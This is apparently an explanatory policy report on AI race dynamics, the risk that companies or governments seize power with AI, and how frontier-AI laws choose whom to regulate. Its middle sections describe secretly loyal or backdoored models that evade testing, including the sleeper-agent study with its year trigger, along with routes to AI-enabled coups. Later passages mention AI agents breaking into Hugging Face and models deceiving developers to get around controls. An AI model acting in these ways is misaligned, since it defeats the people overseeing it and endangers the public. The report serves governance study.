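Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already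 moved from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also lists four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down while a rival kept going, which Alder and Birch would never do.

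But smaller research projects continued during the delay, and UA.News says they will make up for some of the lost time. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

The delay may also have cost less than it appears. Anthropic had just gone public, and its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index on the same day. These details come from the longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

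Amodei thinks caution can benefit a company. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the method works but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to go faster. In the formula, good recruits lower g for a cautious firm, but they would have to be very valuable to make up for its falling behind the leading developers.

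### Calls for everyone to slow down

An open letter in March 2023 asked all AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In terms of the payoff table, these evaluators could help each firm see whether the other was keeping a truce. However, Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other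 forces were still pushing for speed. One of them is Nvidia, which supplies the developers' chips and whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

By November Amodei was arguing that only a law could make every company comply. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on more capable successors, and he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. This would slow the rate at which AI systems could improve one another and give people time to study them. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it wants for the industry, as the formula would predict, because no firm loses its place when all of them have to wait.

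Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI also wants the industry to agree on common safety rules, because cautious companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks (UA.News). The leaders of two competing firms were describing a situation very close to the prisoner's dilemma.

They also have an interest in the answer. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks such regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is now watching AI closely and most people are wary of the industry. The firms in the table would also gain from a rule that made them both cautious, so self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong.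 But it is a good reason to check whether a proposed rule would slow the leaders or only their smaller rivals.

A private agreement between AI developers to slow down might not be legal, because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce and could treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The White House accord that six companies signed in September would not settle the matter, since it is voluntary.

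### Governments race and hide accidents too

The table would look much the same if Alder and Birch were countries. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, partly because each feared falling behind. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at a government weapons laboratory wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe, but the public didn't see his memo until 2013.

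The Soviet government never admitted the military cause of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and it took about 30 years to acknowledge a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at its Mayak plant. The 12 weeks between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email are short by comparison, but the comparison is unfair to governments because it sets some of their worst cases against incidents that companies chose to disclose, and nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

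Governments can generally hide an accident for longer than companies can. They can classify the evidence and imprison an official who leaks it, whereas a company's victims can sue it and its employees can resign and talk. Even a democratic government tries to control the news. After the Medicare breach, the head of information security at the Australian agency planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. But the public knows this because a senator asked for the documents and the minister released them (Information Age).

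A government has one advantage over a company in the payoff table, because it is supposed to protect its citizens and so should treat harm to them as its own loss. If a government ran Alder and all the public harm fell on its own citizens, hurrying would gain $6 billion and cost $36 billion, so it would choose caution. The advantage disappears if most of the harm falls abroad, as it did in the Medicare case. It also disappears if the government thinks the slower side will lose a war, because g is then far larger than any profit.

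We can sort the failures of 2026 by asking what government ownership or a lack of competitors would have changed. A government owner might have counted more of the harm as its own, and competition law would not have prevented an agreement with a foreign rival. But it would still have had that rival, and so a reason to keep tests running after an alert. A developer with no competitors could have stopped the tests without falling behind. Neither public ownership nor a monopoly would have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, since a government laboratory can misread a contractor's set-up just as easily.

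## Is a company or a government more likely to seize power with AI?

A company has to obey its government, which can fine it, search its offices or shut it down. Some researchers worry that a frontier AI developer could become powerful enough to stop obeying. Others think presidents or dictators are more likely to seize power with AI because they already command armies. The non-state actors in this comparison are frontier developers and the people who run them. It mostly leaves out malicious users because they depend on AI that someone else controls.

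Taking over one country means overcoming its police, army and courts. Taking over the world would require a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom popularised in 2014 for a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else. A large lead is not always decisive. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but in 1947 it had about a dozen and could not have conquered and occupied the Soviet Union with them.

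### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove an important obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. A ruler who could replace them with AI systems and robots would no longer need their consent.

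Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, extends the argument to tax revenue. Governments depend on taxes from people's wages and production, so they need citizens willing to work and pay. If data centres produced most of the revenue, a government would have much less reason to bargain with its citizens. Ball leads a policy team at OpenAI, one of the companies that might end up with the power.

Replacing people with AI would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 500 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only five people know and AI does the rest of the work, that chance is about 95%.

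None of this is possible with current AI. Forethought writes about systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and robots that can do a soldier's job. There is also no record from which to estimate the risk. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

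### Loyal machines and secret ones

An army could train its robots to obey one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that they follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The robots learn to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, they would therefore carry out an illegal order, including one to arrest the parliament.

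An AI's loyalty could also be hidden. A chief executive who had replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help to build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later the army might buy a descendant and test it thoroughly without detecting the loyalty.

Some evidence suggests that such a model could pass its tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But this trigger was simple, and loyalty to a person would be much harder to build because it would have to guide the model's choices in situations its makers had never imagined.

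A few people might also keep the best AI to themselves. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion AI workers, each working about five times as many hours as a person, for the equivalent of 5 billion to 50 billion people. This assumes the AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation, the same chips would do the work of 5 million to 50 million people, which is still far more than the 130,000 the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. The group in charge could set its AI to designing weapons or breaking into the army's machines. The group might not need to control the whole army, because in past coups a few battalions have been enough when the rest stayed in their barracks.

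A head of government, unlike a company's chief executive, can openly demand that the army's machines obey him. But the company trains the models, so Forethought sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger when it comes to hidden loyalties, where a model is secretly trained to serve someone. Either leader could keep the best systems for himself.

### A lead of a few months

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the few months separating the leading American developers could still make one of them dominant. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, two companies could remain a few months apart while the difference between their models became enormous.

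Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its only rival. On 1 January, its models become able to do AI research, which makes its progress ten times faster. The rival reaches the same point on 1 April. The table uses these invented figures and shows each company's progress since AI took over the research, measured in months of work at the old speed.

| Date | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
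| 1 January | 0 | −3 | 3 months |
| 1 April | 30 | 0 | 30 months |
| 1 July | 60 | 30 | 30 months |

By April the rival is 30 months behind in capability, although it is never more than three months behind on the calendar. Thirty months is about the gap between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the models of May 2025. If research kept accelerating after April, the rival would fall further behind.

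The result depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made research only one and a half times as fast, a three-month lead would become four and a half months, which would not be enough to take over a country. Research might speed up much less than tenfold if it still had to wait for experiments to run or new chips to arrive. A rival could also steal the leader's model. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader would pull far ahead, but says much depends on how fast AI improves at that stage.

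She describes two ways the leading company could then become dangerous. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would need it to defend the country against other people's AI. If the company had trained the models to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on AI that only appeared to serve it. Or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

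Cotra proposes two rules to prevent this. A company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally and train its models to obey the law instead of the company. It would also need internal controls to stop its chief executive from secretly training a model to do otherwise.

Under the sales rule, the army and rival companies could buy the same AI that the leading company uses, and everyone would know how capable it was. But the leading company would still own its data centres, and it might run a million copies of a model while the army could afford to run only a thousand. Malicious users would be among the customers too, unless the rule let the company turn some buyers away.

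Requiring AI systems to obey the law prevents only what the law forbids. Forethought describes a hypothetical company that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. If no law forbids building a hidden loyalty into the next model, these AI engineers will build one when management asks. A government that could rewrite the law could also redirect every model that obeyed it, so a rule meant to restrain companies might make a president more powerful.

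Cotra says both rules would need an outside body to check that companies comply. In the Hugging Face case, she and her fellow investigators could look only at the dates OpenAI allowed.

Another option is to keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and worries that a closer race would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, is more confident in competition. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He thinks that several competing developers are much safer than one, that open-weight models add further protection, and that people could use each company's AI to check the others'. He would change his mind if he believed that a single model could threaten human extinction. Naam and Cotra therefore differ mainly over how dangerous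 one badly trained or stolen model would be.

### The company's own government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, considers who would rule if the first project to build artificial general intelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage. It compares a private company, a single government and a group of governments, and judges the company least likely to rule the world. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to. The note predicts that a government would do so, and a reader of Cotra's essay also thought nationalisation much more likely than a company seizing power.

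If a government led the AI race, no higher authority could send police to stop it, as a government could with a company. Other countries could threaten it with war or refuse to sell it the parts it needs to make chips, but those steps are much more drastic than sending police to a company's office.

Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy*, a newspaper column, compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, a British trading firm that raised its own army, fought wars, collected taxes and governed much of India. By 1803 its army was larger than Britain's. Yet the firm never overpowered the British government, which tightened its control from 1773 and took over the firm's territory and army in 1858. The people of Bengal had no government able to control the company in this way. A company that cannot defeat its own government may still be able to dominate a weaker country, perhaps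 with its own government's approval.

A government's advantage in force may not last. Human soldiers can arrest a chief executive whatever software his company has written, but robot soldiers might not be able to if they ran on his company's models or if those models could hack into them. The more a government automates its forces, the less this advantage protects it from the company that supplies the AI. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

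Governments also may not be watching these companies closely. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the results or can impose sanctions, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). In the example above, a government that knew nothing between January and April would miss 30 months' worth of progress.

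A government also has to be willing to act. The US Defense Department showed that it would punish a developer when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but Anthropic had close competitors that could take over its government work. A government would find it much harder to act against the only company able to defend its computer networks. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities.

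The reply to Cotra is therefore convincing about the present but less convincing about the future she describes. The government would have to notice the company's lead and act while soldiers and police could still stop the company.

Even if a company is less likely than a government to seize power, a takeover by a company might be worse. Forethought's note points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a way to control political power. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him could ignore his board. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders.

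### Torges's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of humanity's future. Of that, about 8 percentage points come from routes in which company leaders act without a head of government. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Like the earlier note, Torges rates companies lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

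He counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-term direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. The limit of 25 people applies to a whole coalition, so a president with 15 allies who joined a chief executive with another 15 would not count. His figures would be lower with a limit of five people. He leaves out terrorist groups, international organisations and individual military officers because he considers them less likely to succeed. Including some of the less likely routes might raise the total to about 25%.

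All the figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century. They also assume that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both would put the chance that both happen and a takeover occurs at 0.6 × 23%, or about 14%. A takeover by the AI systems themselves would be a separate risk.

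Torges gave each route a probability range and added up the midpoints. The range for an autocracy overtaking the democracies is 2% to 10%, so that route adds 6 percentage points to the total. He notes that the leading autocracy is behind in AI, but it could steal models, sabotage competitors, try a different technical approach or put state money into data centres and factories. He thinks its chances improve if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because industrial capacity would then matter more.

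Choosing the midpoint of a wide range raises the total. This range runs from 2 to 10, so its midpoint is 6, while its geometric mean, √(2 × 10), is about 4.5. Using the geometric mean for the other wide ranges would also lower the total, and Torges says the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

The ranges come from his gut feelings and from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The model can keep his guesses consistent, but it can't make them more accurate. One input is a 70% chance that a country achieves a decisive strategic advantage, a figure he is fairly uncertain about. Halving it to 35% would roughly halve most of his estimates and bring the total to about 12%. The companies' share of the total would hardly change, because nearly every route uses the same input, so his ranking of companies and governments depends much less on that guess than his total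 does.

If company routes to power work in this way, Torges's estimates also imply a chance of about 11% (8% divided by 70%) that company leaders would take over their own country. That is high for something that has never happened in a large democracy, especially coming from someone who thinks governments are the greater danger.

Forethought's papers, Torges's estimates and the 80,000 Hours analysis are connected, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation of one another. Torges says much of his analysis is already in the other two, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours analysis, is a researcher at Forethought.

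Torges also sets aside cases in which nobody deliberately seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that hold back lose to their competitors. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to care what voters want. The companies use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion towards more automation. Ordinary people could permanently lose their power without a coup, and it would make little sense to ask whether a company or a government had taken it.

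### When a company and a government join forces

Torges's figures make governments look much more dangerous than companies, but the result depends partly on how one counts alliances between them. A president who takes power with the help of an AI company belongs equally among the routes that involve a head of government and those that involve a company leader. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for 8 of the 23 points. If alliances account for at least 3.5 more, company leaders are also involved in at least half of the total risk.

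An alliance between the company and the head of government solves each partner's main problem. The company has the best AI but fears its own government and has no army, which the head of government can provide in return for the AI he or she depends on the company for. Their cooperation also removes the check that Forethought's note relies on, because the official who ought to stop the company is now its partner.

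In an illustrative story from 80,000 Hours, it is hard to say who has taken power, because the government takes control of AI companies that end up controlling it. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, makes a breakthrough, and the US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, the council's AI predicts economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives of the two companies are strong enough to seize the council openly, but they don't need to.

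In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which elections continue and most people get richer. Voters choose the candidate who offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato thinks something similar has already begun. In *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), he calls the relationship between Washington and a few AI companies that answer to shareholders "mutual capture." China, in his view, has resolved the tension between public and private power by abolishing the distinction. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a company or the government would seize power there. His description fits the United States less well. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the 2026 fight between the Defense Department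 and Anthropic over who could set limits on the use of AI as a warning shot, but the fight also shows that the two sides had not yet merged.

### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also ranks governments above companies among the actors he most fears will use AI to seize or entrench power.

| Rank | Actor | Why he worries | What makes the risk smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
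| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Its AI is behind America's |
| 2 | Democracies with advanced AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the usual safeguards | Courts, elections and other checks, though some are weakening |
| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run powerful AI on them | They do not develop frontier models |
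| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the data centres, the expertise and many millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

Amodei's first two entries resemble Torges's two largest routes, but Amodei gives no probabilities and asks a broader question. He includes mass surveillance and propaganda within one country, whereas Torges counts only permanent control of the world's future. A party with about 100 million members could rule oppressively for decades and still not meet Torges's limit of 25 people, unless a few leaders held all the power.

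Amodei wants democracies to use military AI except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* explains. His main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would control them.

He has an obvious interest in ranking his own industry last, and he admits that it is awkward for him to discuss the danger from AI companies. Fear of China also supports his call for limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that some people also point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. But a chief executive who cared only about government contracts would probably not have ranked democratic governments second.

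By September Amodei seemed to see the dangers from companies and governments as more similar. Obsolete's hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes him telling CBS that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He wanted a group of elected governments to share in overseeing it, though he was unsure about handing it over to them. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department came between the essay and the interview. The dispute may have taught him something about governments, but it also gave him another reason to keep any one of them from controlling his company.

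## Should the law regulate the model, its use or the developer?

A law to restrain AI companies needs a trigger that covers the right ones. The trigger is the fact that brings somebody under the law. In model-based regulation, it is a property of an AI model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. In use-based regulation, it is what somebody does with an AI system, such as ranking job applicants. In entity-based regulation, it is a feature of the organisation that develops AI, such as its revenue or research spending. Among non-state actors, these laws mainly target frontier developers, but smaller firms also matter because they can supply malicious users.

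Other areas of law already use each of these triggers. A new medicine needs approval whoever makes it, drunk driving is banned in any car, and a very large bank faces stricter rules because of its size.

The best argument for model-based rules is that they can apply before a model is released, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. They also impose no duties on a hospital or shop that uses the model. Use-based rules aim at the harm itself, which helps because the same model can write a wedding speech or a fraudulent email. Regulators that already supervise banks or hospitals also know what can go wrong there. Entity-based rules can govern how a company works. The break-in at Hugging Face came from how OpenAI ran its own tests, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

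### What a computation threshold misses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that developers should be the main target of regulation. Ball wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's science office, and now works for OpenAI.

One example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). Legislators later added a second condition, that the computation had cost at least $100 million. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and most supporters treated the number as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

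Ball and Ramakrishnan accept rough proxies, which the law uses all the time, but they think training compute is becoming a worse one. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It did better when given more computation after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

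Training computation is also hard to count. If a developer uses one model to write practice problems for another, the law has to settle whether the computation spent writing them counts. It also has to settle whether a failed training run counts when the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and how to count the computation of a model that keeps learning after its release. These questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

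A fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies will pass 10^26 operations, and a small regulator will have to spread its attention across all of them. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts that gain at about 400% a year. If, a little more cautiously, we assume that the computation needed falls by three-quarters each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

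Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against regulating models based on whether they can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. They say that researchers still disagree about how to measure such abilities, and that the abilities may appear halfway through training. The rule would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

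Some risks have little to do with any single model. A careless company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. It might also create a danger by letting a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology work with a weaker model that knows some.

### The trouble with regulating uses

The most worrying behaviour of advanced AI may begin in training, long before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model has learned to deceive people, its users are the least able to discover this and may be the ones it deceives. To regulate use, legislators would also have to predict what people will do with a technology that can be used for almost anything.

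Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than rules for developers, because there are far more users than developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025. The bill would have required a written risk plan and an impact assessment wherever AI made a decision that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or similar services. It defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered steps leading up to the final one. A plumbing business that advertised for an apprentice on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advert.

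That is a strong objection to HB 1709, but a narrower bill could have covered only the software that rejects applicants. The argument from deception is more general, because the plumber could not detect a flaw that the developer had missed, however the bill was drafted. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses are worthwhile, but doubt that such rules can deal with the risks of frontier models.

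### A trigger based on spending

Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models would count. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and they suggest a legislature could use spending on computation instead, or require both.

One argument for regulating the developer is that AI companies resemble banks more than drug makers. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. A widely used AI system is closer to the bank account because its developer keeps updating it and defending it against new attacks, so checking it once before release isn't enough.

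An entity-based law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers alter their models constantly, so a law that required a safety report for each new model would have to specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and to file an extra report before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

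The trigger does not determine what a company must do once the law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties. They consider some kind of disclosure prudent but endorse nothing more specific. A stricter law might require a risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would treat AI laboratories like nuclear power stations, with operating licences, constant inspections and security clearances for staff.

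Spending is also a proxy, and it can fail for the same reason as computation. If the cost of reaching a dangerous ability falls by three quarters each year, $1 billion will soon be far more than anyone needs to reach it. The sample definition also excludes a company that spends heavily on a narrow model for designing proteins. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for the leading companies, which will probably keep spending the most whatever a given ability costs.

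### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models. The model rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

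The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about fixed numbers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers through its AI Office.

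California's SB 53 sets one threshold for the model and another for the developer. The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

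Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

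SB 53 makes some of a company's own promises binding, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, would therefore be lawful if the developer published and explained the change in that time.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Most parts of it require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the break-in.

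New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and they require identical safety frameworks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

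Most of the differences make New York's law stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the thresholds, which it must review every year. Large, privately held developers in New York must also name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

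| Law | Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Documentation; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
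| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | Reports on new models, incident reports in 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours, and large developers file ownership details | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

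California could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million. In the hypothetical race between Alder and Birch, each firm made $2 billion more by hurrying, so neither fine would have changed its choice. The American laws may still affect behaviour, since a company that breaks its own published promises can lose customers and staff. The clause that sets California's fine covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty.

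### Who escapes?

The weaknesses of each trigger are easier to see with four organisations. All the figures are invented.

A large company has trained a general assistant with 5 × 10^26 operations. It spends $4 billion a year on AI research and has $20 billion in revenue. A small firm has found a more efficient method and trained a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It spends $60 million a year, and its model is unusually good at virology. A third organisation, an adapter, has downloaded an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It trains the model further with 10^24 operations, spends $5 million a year and sells the result to employers, who use it to rank job applicants. A government laboratory with a $2 billion AI budget has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that looks for weaknesses in foreign computer networks.

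| Organisation | Model: over 10^26 operations | Use: decisions about jobs, loans or insurance | Developer: over $1 billion on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Covered | Covered if a customer uses the assistant this way | Covered |
| Small firm | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Adapter | Depends on whose computation counts | Covered | Escapes |
| Government laboratory | Over the threshold | Escapes | Over the threshold |

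The small firm escapes all three, although its model might help a malicious user more than the large company's would. Europe's lower threshold would cover the firm if it sold the model there. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of gap perhaps the more concerning objection to their proposal, and admit they have no very good answer to it. They think that if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess such models, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They are more confident about spending heavily on defences, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. California's legislators acknowledged the same gap in SB 53, finding that smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

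A law could narrow the gap by putting a light duty on many developers. It could require anyone who trains a model with more than, say, 10^24 operations to run a standard set of safety tests, and impose the heavy duties only on those whose models do badly. Because the tests would be compulsory, developers could not avoid the heavy duties by choosing not to test. But the tests would have to be hard to cheat, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the abilities that matter most.

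Whether the rules cover the adapter depends on their wording. California counts only the computation that the developer itself has used, so the adapter, which has used 10^24 operations, is not covered. The European Commission's guidelines treat an adapter as the developer of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the original computation, and here they took 0.5%. That is sensible for a firm that adapts a model to rank job applicants, but less reassuring when a firm strips out a model's safeguards, which Ball notes often takes very little computation. The company that trained the original still has duties, but it can't take back the copies.

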